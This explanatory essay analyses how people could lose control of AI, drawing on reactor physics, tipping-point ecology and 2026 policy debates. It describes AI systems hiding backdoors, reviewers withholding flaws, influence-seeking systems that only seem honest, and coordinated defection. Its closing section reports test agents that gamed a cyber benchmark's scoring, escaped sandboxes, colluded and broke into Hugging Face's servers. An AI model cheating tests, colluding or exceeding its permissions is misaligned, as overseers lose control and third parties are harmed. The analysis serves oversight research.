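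A larger safety margin gives defenders little extra time against fast growth. If they hired enough staff to double the number of copies they could remove, to 20,000, they would gain only one doubling time, or one day if the copies double daily. Cutting their response time from 14 days to 7 would help much more, since the copies would multiply 128-fold instead of 16,384-fold before the defenders responded.

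The correction also has to remove copies faster than the AI makes them. If the copies double each day and defenders then delete 40 percent of them, 100 copies become 200 and the deletions leave 120, so the number keeps growing.

If each doubling takes less time than the last, a response that was once quick enough may later be too slow. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, software becomes 32 times as efficient in the first two years. If nothing limited it, it would improve roughly another 8,000-fold in the next two. Legislators who took two years to pass a law would have to deal with a far larger change in the second period than in the first.

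An AI company can switch off its own model in minutes, so it can keep up with growth that a parliament can't. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI's efficiency at choosing experiments doubled every three months. If that continued, AI would become 256 times as efficient during two years of lawmaking. Efficiency at one research skill doesn't measure danger, but the finished law might apply to systems very different from those its drafters had in mind.

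### How delayed neutrons make reactors controllable

A nuclear reactor follows the same arithmetic, with numbers that engineers can measure. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use the letter k for the average number of further splits that each split causes. When k is 1, the reactor's power stays constant, and when k is 1.001, each generation of neutrons is 0.1 percent larger than the one before.

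Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out almost instantly. In a typical reactor they last about a ten-thousandth of a second, so there are about 10,000 generations per second. If all neutrons were prompt, a k of 1.001 would multiply the power about 22,000 times in one second, according to BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV* (2018), a set of university lecture notes. That is about 14 doublings, or roughly two weeks of growth for a process that doubles daily. If neutrons lasted about twice as long, the power would still grow 117-fold in a second, which BYU calls far too rapid to control.

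But about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come out late, released by fragments of the split atoms after an average of about 12.8 seconds. These delayed neutrons stretch the average time between generations to about 0.083 seconds (0.0065 × 12.8), more than 800 times as long as for prompt neutrons alone. At a k of 1.001, the power now takes nearly a minute to double and rises only 1.2 percent in a second. If an operator needs ten seconds to push in a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, the power rises by about 13 percent in that time. A training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency notes that reactors would be very difficult to control without delayed neutrons.

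This protection works only while the prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction by themselves. Once k passes about 1.0065, they can, and the reactor is "prompt critical". According to *Stable Period Equation 108*, a page from a US Department of Energy training handbook, the power grows faster and faster as the reactor approaches this point, with no abrupt change when it gets there. A reactor that gets close is already likely to suffer damage.

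### Chicago in 1942 and Chernobyl in 1986

Fermi's pile in Chicago had a k of about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way to prompt critical. His team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time, and after each step Fermi calculated where the neutron count would level off. A man with an axe stood ready to cut the rope holding up an emergency rod, and others stood above the pile with a neutron-absorbing liquid. Fermi let the pile's power reach about half a watt, less than a torch uses, and then shut it down.

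At Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, operators running a low-power test had pulled out nearly all the control rods. In most reactors, rising heat slows the reaction, but in this design, steam forming in the cooling water could speed it up. When the operators pressed the emergency button, the rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in. Their graphite tips pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly sped up the reaction there. Within seconds, the reactor went past prompt critical, its power rose to perhaps 100 times its normal maximum, and explosions destroyed it.

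The Chernobyl operators had a shutdown system, but it was too slow for the state they had put the reactor in, and at first it increased the reactor's power. Fermi knew before he started the first reactor how much margin he had for controlling it.

### How AI differs from a reactor

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow it down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The comparison fits the arithmetic well, but Fermi's team could count neutrons while the pile was still too small to sustain a reaction, and predict from the counts which layer of uranium and graphite would be enough. AI researchers have no equivalent measurement, and estimates of r run from 0.4 to 3.6, so nobody can say how close AI research is to its threshold, or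 whether it has one within reach.

The delays in AI research also depend on people. The delay of about 13 seconds before uranium fragments release their late neutrons is fixed by physics, but a company decides how long to test a new model or let staff review its work. Competing companies have a reason to shorten these delays, but governments could require longer ones.

More capable AI could shorten response times too. The growth factor depends only on the ratio of t to d, so people would be no worse off if AI monitors noticed problems twice as fast whenever the process ran twice as fast. Some parts of a response won't speed up, such as getting a court order or sending someone to a data centre. People would also have to trust the AI monitors, which is harder if the monitors come from the same company as the system they watch.

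### Systems that nobody understands

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at EPFL in Switzerland, warned in a 2026 editorial in *Science* that AI is developing faster than people can understand it. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes their fear that people will come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide".

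Horvitz and West had several developments in mind, according to *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report on their editorial. AI increasingly designs and refines other AI, in mathematical spaces with too many dimensions for human intuition. AI systems also exchange messages in large groups, and these messages may drift away from human language and reasoning. Meanwhile, AI systems learn a great deal about people by talking with them. Horvitz and West think people must remain able to question, audit and redirect AI systems, because watching what they do is not enough.

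Self-improvement would make AI harder to understand. Engineers can't fully explain how today's models work, but they can usually explain how they trained them. If AI systems designed the training method, chose the data and wrote the tests, people would no longer be able to explain the training either.

People control many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it worked. They could see whether a fever came down, and could stop giving the drug if it caused bleeding. Pettersen similarly argues that people don't need to understand every part of an AI system as long as they can investigate and challenge it where it matters. For example, someone refused a loan needs to know what information the system used and who is responsible for the decision.

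Aspirin doesn't behave differently when a doctor is watching, but an AI system might. Observing a system from outside is a poor substitute for understanding it if the system might hide what it is doing, or if the harm takes years to appear. People who don't understand a system also have to correct it more crudely, like a driver who replaces a whole engine because he doesn't know which part is making it knock. AI companies can usually go back to an older model as a crude correction, so they need to keep one that people trust and could still work with.

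Slower progress would help here only if people used the time to study the systems, which would otherwise remain just as hard to understand.

### Overseers weaker than what they oversee

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener asked whether a creator could lose a game to his own creature. aelkus explains in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* that Wiener's answer was yes, if the possible moves are knowable, a clear rule scores them, and the machine can adjust its play to score better. The machine doesn't need a mind like a person's. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had already written a draughts program that learned to beat him.

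Samuel kept control of the computer that beat him at draughts, because he could see who had won and could turn it off. People can oversee something more capable than they are if its work is easier to check than to produce. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute, and a small computer program can check a mathematical proof that no person could have found. But people can't quickly check whether a twenty-year plan for an economy is good, or whether a very large program contains a deliberate flaw.

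Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 changes to a company's software in a month, and 5 of them hide a way for it to get in later. If staff have time to read 100 changes at random, they have about a 5 percent chance of reading at least one of the five. If they recognise half of the flaws they read, their chance of catching one is about 2.5 percent. An AI reviewer that read all 10,000 changes would have a 41 percent chance of catching at least one, even if it recognised only one flaw in ten.

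That calculation assumes that the reviewer misses flaws at random and reports the ones it finds. A reviewer built from the same model might overlook exactly the flaws that the first system thought were well hidden, or notice them and not report them. Staff could test the reviewer by planting flaws, but only ones they can think of.

People could keep oversight from falling behind by checking the first generation of AI and having each generation check the next, slightly stronger one. This makes each check easier, but the chain depends on all of them. If each check has a 95 percent chance of succeeding, and a failure can't be repaired, a chain of ten checks has about a 60 percent chance of holding.

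### The price of stopping

People can notice a problem in time, understand it and still be unwilling to pay to correct it. When stopping is expensive, they want to be surer that something is wrong. Suppose an AI system might cause $100 billion in damage. If switching it off costs $1 billion, it is worth doing at a 1 percent chance of damage. If people have come to rely on the system and switching it off costs $50 billion, they will need to think the chance is at least 50 percent. Gathering that much evidence takes time, so the entanglement that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about also slows the response.

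An AI company that stops loses ground to its rivals. OpenAI did pause its own model training after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, according to Axios, so a company can pause at least for a while. A much longer pause would be harder. Amodei has described American companies as rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that slowing down would reduce the American lead less than this implies. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely. They learn from American models and published methods, so an American slowdown would deprive them of some of that help. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or methods would use up part of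 the American lead but probably not all of it. This depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following, which is hard to measure from outside.

### Is control impossible in principle?

Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that a perfect test for harmful AI can't exist, no matter how much time or money is spent on it. Their argument builds on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936.

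Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a tester existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite of what the tester predicts, stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever and running forever otherwise. The tester would be wrong about this program, so no tester can always be right.

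Any program can be given a final instruction that harms people. If the original program is harmless, the new one causes harm only if the original finishes. A perfect harm tester would therefore reveal whether the original program stops, and Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system could run any program, so a tester meant to contain it would have to work on every program.

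Their proof is valid, but nobody needs to run every program. A program that prints the numbers from one to ten will clearly stop. Programmers already use checking tools that sort programs into safe, unsafe and unknown, and a cautious company can refuse to run the unknown ones. Engineers have also proved that particular programs follow their specifications, including seL4, a small operating-system core that they wrote with a proof in mind. If a computer cuts off every program after an hour, nobody needs to predict which ones would stop on their own.

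The theorem also applies to software that people write. No tester can judge every possible spreadsheet, yet banks use spreadsheets safely enough. If undecidability made control impossible, people would have lost control of ordinary computers long ago.

Proving a large AI model safe is still difficult in practice, because the model consists of billions of numbers that nobody arranged to be easy to check, and nobody has defined "harm" precisely enough for a mathematical proof. A company that ran only AI systems it could prove safe would have to give up the models it sells today. Research could reduce this serious obstacle, although it could not overturn Turing's theorem.

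Roman Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt argue on different grounds in the magazine *Nautilus* that controlling a superintelligent AI is impossible. They say control would require people to explain the AI's choices, predict them and verify those explanations and predictions. But only someone as intelligent as the AI could predict exactly what it would do. They compare people trying to control such a system to an ant trying to control a football game.

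Control requires less prediction than this argument assumes. A beginner playing the world chess champion can't predict the champion's moves, but can predict that the champion will win and won't move a rook diagonally. Overseers likewise need to know that a system will stay within certain limits, not every choice it will make inside them. The hard part is building limits that a more capable system can't get around, since a superintelligent system might not accept them the way a chess player accepts the rules.

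Hunt and Yampolskiy also object that people can only ever have probabilistic confidence in AI systems, which they consider unacceptable when the stakes are so high. People also have only probabilistic confidence in bridges, so this is an argument about how much risk to accept. It has some force if control must last forever, because with a constant 1 percent risk of disaster each year, the chance of getting through 500 years is less than 1 percent. But if people halved the risk every year, starting at 1 percent, the total risk over all time would stay below 2 percent. Permanent control therefore requires safety to improve quickly enough, which is demanding but not impossible.

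Hunt and Yampolskiy dismiss the idea of pulling the plug because they expect a superintelligent AI to have copies in many places and to anticipate every attempt to turn it off. aelkus complains that people who reason like this define an opponent that nobody could stop, as in a horror film, and then debate how to stop it. The complaint is fair when those people go on to propose a clever trap, but Hunt and Yampolskiy recommend a pause before anyone builds such a system, which follows from their assumptions.

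### Anthropic's attempt to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to work on the model's alignment and better protect its weights. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work fell short.

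Anthropic decided to hold back general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security research in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. He hopes to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor and that successor builds the next without human involvement or understanding.

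Some evidence suggests that AI development is accelerating. WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

The waiting period that Amodei called "a control rod" works more like delayed neutrons. It makes each generation take longer, but it can't stop the reaction as a control rod can by bringing k below 1. Delayed neutrons also help only because the reaction can't sustain itself without them. Likewise, a waiting period will slow progress much less if research with older models can keep progress accelerating while a new model is on hold.

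The AI Futures Project found something similar when it modelled Anthropic's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because other research at Anthropic continues during the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to calculate how waiting periods would affect the arrival of superintelligence. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered a different policy, limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable.

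| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| **Six-week delay of one training run** | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later (Lifland) |
| **14-day wait for every new model** | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later (Lifland), and superintelligence 37 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
| **60-day wait** | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
| **60 to 90-day wait** | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later (Lifland) |
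| **15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research** | The intelligence explosion arrives about a year later (Larsen and Dean) |

A wait that applies to every new model can postpone superintelligence by more than the length of the wait, because the delay accumulates with each generation. In Gould and Bostock's calculation, a 60-day wait postpones it by 126 days. A single delay doesn't accumulate.

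These figures are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and the group that built it favours a much longer slowdown. They also measure only postponement, which was not Anthropic's main reason for delaying the training run. Better security could make an AI model easier to correct even if the model arrived no later. For example, if nobody can steal its weights, the company can still turn off every copy. Six weeks might be enough to fix a known security weakness, but it is very little time to solve alignment.

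Outsiders also can't easily check the measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original training date, and that Anthropic will decide when the safety work is good enough. The company also decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share sale prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes the company postponed something. The outside evaluators Amodei promised in September have begun work and may be able to check the rest.

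Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how much time people need. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Larsen and Dean also think the year their cap would provide probably isn't enough, and would use it to set up something more lasting.

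The right length for a waiting period depends on how quickly people can find flaws in a new model. If Anthropic's staff need 10 days to discover a dangerous flaw, a 14-day wait will stop the model from passing it on to its successor. If they need 90 days, a 60-day wait will be too short, even though it would postpone superintelligence by four months.

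## Can a gradual loss end in a sudden one?

People could lose control over AI a little at a time for years and then lose the rest in a week. Researchers often treat gradual and sudden loss as separate dangers. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists them as two of six catastrophic risks. If a gradual loss can turn into a sudden one, tests designed to detect only sudden loss could miss its gradual beginning.

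### Four clocks

"Gradual" and "sudden" can describe the growth of AI's capabilities, the loss of human control, the passing of the point of no return, or people's realization of what has happened. One can be sudden while another is gradual. The *Titanic* took two hours and forty minutes to sink, but within seconds the iceberg had opened too many compartments for the ship to stay afloat, and many passengers didn't believe they were in danger until much later.

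| | Capability grows | People lose control | Point of no return | People notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeover as Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe it** | Fast | At once | Before the AI system acts openly | Too late |
| **Very capable AI arrives within a year, and governments hand it their decisions over the next twenty** | Fast | Slowly | Some time in those twenty years | Perhaps when they try to take a decision back |
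| **The blackout of 2003** | Slowly, as the grid grew over decades | In minutes | None, since the power came back | When the lights went out |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | Slowly | Slowly | Perhaps long before the last step | Bit by bit, without agreeing on what has happened |

Debates about whether AI will improve quickly are mostly about capability. Someone who expects slow progress in AI can still expect a sudden loss of control, because a system that has hardly changed in years can fail in minutes.

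### A lake that turns murky

A tipping point is a threshold at which a slow change in conditions causes a fast change of state that is hard to reverse. The standard example is a shallow lake. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) explains that water plants keep the water clear by holding the mud in place, taking up nutrients and sheltering the tiny animals that eat algae. The lake can therefore absorb a lot of fertiliser from nearby farms and stay clear. If too much washes in, algae block the light and the plants die. Waves and fish then stir up the mud, fish eat the tiny animals, and the water stays too dark for plants to grow back.

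*Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* uses a computer model of a lake that receives increasing amounts of phosphorus. The lake stays clear until the phosphorus reaches 3.7 milligrams per square metre a day, and then it turns murky. It clears again only when the phosphorus falls to about 1.3 milligrams.

Between those two levels, the lake can be clear or murky depending on its history, and a single disturbance can switch it from one state to the other. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* warns that cutting the water plants might turn a clear lake murky. But Scheffer notes that people can often clear a murky lake by temporarily removing some of its fish. A change that is hard to reverse by undoing its cause may be easier to reverse in another way.

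### The same behaviour in one equation

*Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) uses a simple equation that behaves like the lake:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x can stand for how murky the lake is, and a for the pressure on it, such as the supply of nutrients. The left side is the rate at which x changes, so x stays constant when the right side equals zero. When a is 0, this happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. After a small push away from −1 or 1, x returns to where it was, but 0 is like the top of a hill, where any push sends x toward −1 or 1.

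As a rises slowly, the lower resting point moves up and the hilltop moves down. They meet when a is 2/√27, or about 0.385. Above that value, the lower resting point no longer exists, and x jumps from about −0.58 to 1.15. If someone then reduces a to 0.3, x falls only to about 1.13. It returns to the lower resting point only if a drops below −0.385.

The table shows the lower state as the pressure rises. Any small disturbance shrinks by half in 0.69 ÷ (3x² − 1) units of time.

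| Pressure (a) | Resting point (x) | Smallest push that tips the lake | Time to undo half of a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | −1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| **0.2** | −0.88 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| **0.3** | −0.79 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| **0.38** | −0.63 | 0.11 | 3.6 |

Someone watching only x would see a modest change, from −1 to −0.63, but the push needed to tip the lake has shrunk by almost 90 percent. A storm that did nothing in the early years could now suddenly turn the lake murky.

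### Does society behave like a lake?

Applying this to societies is only an analogy until someone measures the feedbacks. Ecologists know what keeps a lake murky, and they can run experiments. *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* reports that when the feedback between living things and their surroundings was strengthened, the ecosystem's response became less smooth and seemed harder to reverse. Nobody has done a similar experiment with a government that relies on AI.

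Ecologists also disagree about whether shallow lakes have tipping points. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) examined data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. If lakes had two stable states, averaging several years of data should have separated them more clearly into two groups. Instead, the averages moved closer to a single line, with algae increasing as nutrients increased. Only 99 lakes had five years of data, and some lakes may still have tipping points. But a society made of many institutions might also decline smoothly, even if a few of them collapsed abruptly.

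Two recent papers apply the mathematics of tipping points to AI. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) treats human oversight as decaying without investment, because staff leave and standards drift. In its equations, oversight decays faster once it no longer covers everything the AI system does, and rebuilding it takes far more investment than maintaining it would have. Li and Lu acknowledge that nobody has measured a working AI system that meets their conditions for losing control.

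*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models the loss of human skills. It assumes that people learn by practising, need some skill to learn more, forget what they don't use, and delegate more work as AI becomes better at it than they are. In the simulations, people keep more than 80 percent of their skill while AI is less than 80 percent as capable as an expert, but only about 16 percent once it is 90 percent as capable. The drop is sharpest when AI is about 85 percent as capable. In the equations without chance events, skilled people could keep their skills until AI fully matched an expert. The collapse comes earlier in the simulations because chance events push some people's skills too low to recover.

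Park and colleagues used real studies to estimate how fast people forget. In one, 19 experienced doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to look for growths in the bowel then found them about 21 percent less often without it than they had before. Such studies support that estimate, but not the threshold, which Park and colleagues call a hypothesis. They put GPT-4 at 86 percent of expert ability in 2023, so if they are right, some professions may already have passed the threshold. Researchers could check by having professionals stop using AI for several months and testing whether their skills return.

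### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar argument about AI, without equations, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In what she calls decisive risk, a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. It can reach almost every part of society, and each resource it acquires makes it better at acquiring more. In accumulative risk, many AI systems each do limited damage. The harms worsen one another and institutions become less able to recover, until an event they would once have survived makes them collapse.

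She illustrates accumulative risk with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

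Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can spread. But connections also helped people recover from the pandemic. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks, and several vaccines were ready within a year. Her scenario is more convincing about how AI could make a crisis much worse than about whether the collapse would be permanent. Chin and colleagues argue that people can recover from a loss of control only if something at every important level can absorb failures and rebuild. After the 2003 blackout, for example, the rest of society was still working.

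The trigger in this scenario doesn't have to involve AI, since a solar storm could also shut down the grids. The trigger matters less than the fact that AI has already weakened everything else.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, considers financial crises the best real example of this kind of risk. She explains that banks kept less and less cash in reserve during decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its problems didn't lead to stricter rules. This worked until reserves were so low that one shock could spread through the whole system. She also explains that caution about AI may come too late because each decision to use it adds very little risk, so a rule that requires caution only when a decision could be catastrophic might never apply.

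### Christiano's two stages

The AI systems in Kasirzadeh's scenario could all be doing what someone told them to do. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, describes a slow stage in which society gets what it can measure instead of what it wants, followed by a sudden stage that comes from the systems' own aims.

Training works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can count reported crimes, for example, but it can't easily count the crimes it has prevented. If the force rewards an AI system for reducing reports, the system could prevent crimes, but it could also discourage people from reporting them. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the systems become too complicated for people to correct without other AI systems, which people also have to judge by what they can measure.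 Because people really are getting richer, they may never agree that something has gone wrong.

The sudden stage starts with AI training, which tries a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would also score well, because a high score leads people to use it more. Christiano doesn't know how common such systems would be, but he expects them to be hard to remove, because tests for honesty would also favour those best at seeming honest. Influence-seeking systems might be useful for years. Now and then one might fail badly. For example, an automated company might take the money and disappear. But if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one to warn them.

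In Christiano's scenario, people eventually depend on so many AI systems that they couldn't recover if many failed together. He thinks such a failure would most likely happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems stop working as intended, which makes the crisis worse and puts other systems in situations that their training didn't cover. Frightened people also make mistakes. He calls the change from the slow stage to this sudden one a "rapid phase transition".

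Whether AI systems fail independently matters a great deal. Suppose five safeguards each have a 10 percent chance of failing in a crisis. If their failures are independent, all five fail in one crisis out of 100,000 on average. If they all run on the same model and share the same flaw, they could all fail in one out of ten. Dung and Mai also argue that, in AI safety generally, adding safeguards helps much less if they tend to fail together.

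AI systems could also turn against people at about the same time without agreeing on a plan. Suppose there are 100 of them. One abandons its instructions as soon as a crisis starts, a second does so after seeing one system do it, a third after seeing two, and so on, until all 100 have. But if the second system waits to see two instead of one, only the first abandons its instructions, and people deal with it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this arithmetic in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical one doesn't. It suggests that people may not be able to predict a cascade even if they know almost everything about the systems.

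The most influential systems would have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they might try to prevent one. They would have less reason to if they expected people to take their influence away. Christiano wrote in the discussion below the post that he thought people would probably solve alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

He also allows for an ending without any crisis. One day military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carries it out. They would notice suddenly, but they would have passed the point of no return some time before.

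### Two kinds of risk or two stages of one?

Christiano's story combines Kasirzadeh's two kinds of risk, with a slow loss of control making a sudden one possible. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a recorded talk, Christiano says the most likely danger is a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. People there would find it harder to notice an attack or to run things without AI. In the equation's terms, a smaller push could tip them over.

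A sudden loss can happen without a gradual one before it, though. Christiano expects that if AI improved fast enough, things would go wrong inside an AI company before the rest of society depended on AI. Gradual disempowerment could also become complete without a crisis, or it could provoke the kind of revolt Jedlička expects, in which people might suddenly take control back.

Keeping staff who can work without AI and not relying on one supplier would help against a slow loss followed by a shock, but would do very little to stop a system from escaping a laboratory before most people had heard of it. For sudden loss, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For gradual loss, she recommends a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find.

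### Warning signs

People approaching a tipping point need to know how close it is. In the table, the lake takes about ten times as long to recover halfway from a small disturbance when a is 0.38 as when a is 0. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. According to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), this kind of system's recovery rate falls to zero at the tipping point. A lake that recovers slowly also varies more, and its state at one time is a better guide to its state soon afterwards. Researchers can measure both changes without knowing the lake's equation.

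Warning signs have appeared in some real lakes. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes sediment from a lake that alternated between clear and murky for years before it turned murky for good. It also describes an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake. The measurements varied more as the lake approached its tipping point.

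Such signs may come too late. When a is 0.3, the lake is nearly 80 percent of the way to its tipping point but takes only about twice as long to recover as it did at the start. Most of the slowing happens after that. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in some complex systems the signs may appear only very close to the tipping point.

Sometimes there are no warning signs. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) explains that the method assumes people are measuring the part of the system that slows down, and that the old state becomes unstable before the system leaves it. But a large enough shock can push a system out of a state that is still stable. A system can also tip because conditions change too fast, even if it could have adapted to the same change made slowly. A country might adjust if AI took over half of its office work in thirty years,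 but not if this happened in three.

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on nine well-studied lakes. It found changes that looked like true tipping points in only four, and most of the warning signs did no better than chance at predicting change. Signs that combined data on several kinds of plankton did slightly better. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) similarly reports that slower recovery in a hive's temperature did not give useful warning that a honey bee colony would collapse.

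These signs would be even harder to find in a society. A hospital could record how long it takes to return to normal each time its AI system breaks down, and worry if that time grew from a day to a week. But O'Brien and colleagues typically had 17 years of data per lake, and people have used chatbots widely for only about four years. AI also changes so quickly that a hospital might be using a different system after each breakdown.

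Stress tests, which Vredenburgh suggests adapting from banking, measure more directly how large a shock a system can survive. Central banks work out whether a bank would have enough money left after a sudden fall in prices. A government could similarly switch off the AI in its tax office for a week and see what stopped working. This would also give people practice working without AI. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, people who did a fifth of their work without AI kept about 31 percent of their skill instead of 16 percent.

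A stress test covers only the shocks its designers think of. The bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. People would also learn little from drills about AI systems that only seem honest.

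## What have tests and incidents shown so far?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is the best publicly documented case of people losing control of AI systems, because both companies published detailed accounts and outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning. Readers can also use the dates in the record to compare how fast the agents acted with how long people took to respond.

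### The test and the message board

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit security flaws. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and didn't intend to release. About 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI was already selling.

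Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a message in a shared service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. More than 50 other agents found it within a few hours. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers at METR and Redwood Research.

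Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. That search led to the break-in, which did not improve their scores.

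*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a report by Hugging Face's engineers, who inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Under either explanation, the agents were seeking a better test result.

About 700 agents joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, often to help the others. When one agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

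### When the agents acted and when people noticed

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| **May 12 to 26** | Left notes for one another, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both in late May |
| **June 26 and 27** | Gained administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI staff traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
| **July 4 to 7** | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted its security tests |
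| **July 8** | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | |
| **July 11 and 12** | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems | |
| **July 13** | Took their last recorded action there | Hugging Face cut them off |
| **July 16 and 17** | | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
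| **July 19** | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own servers | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
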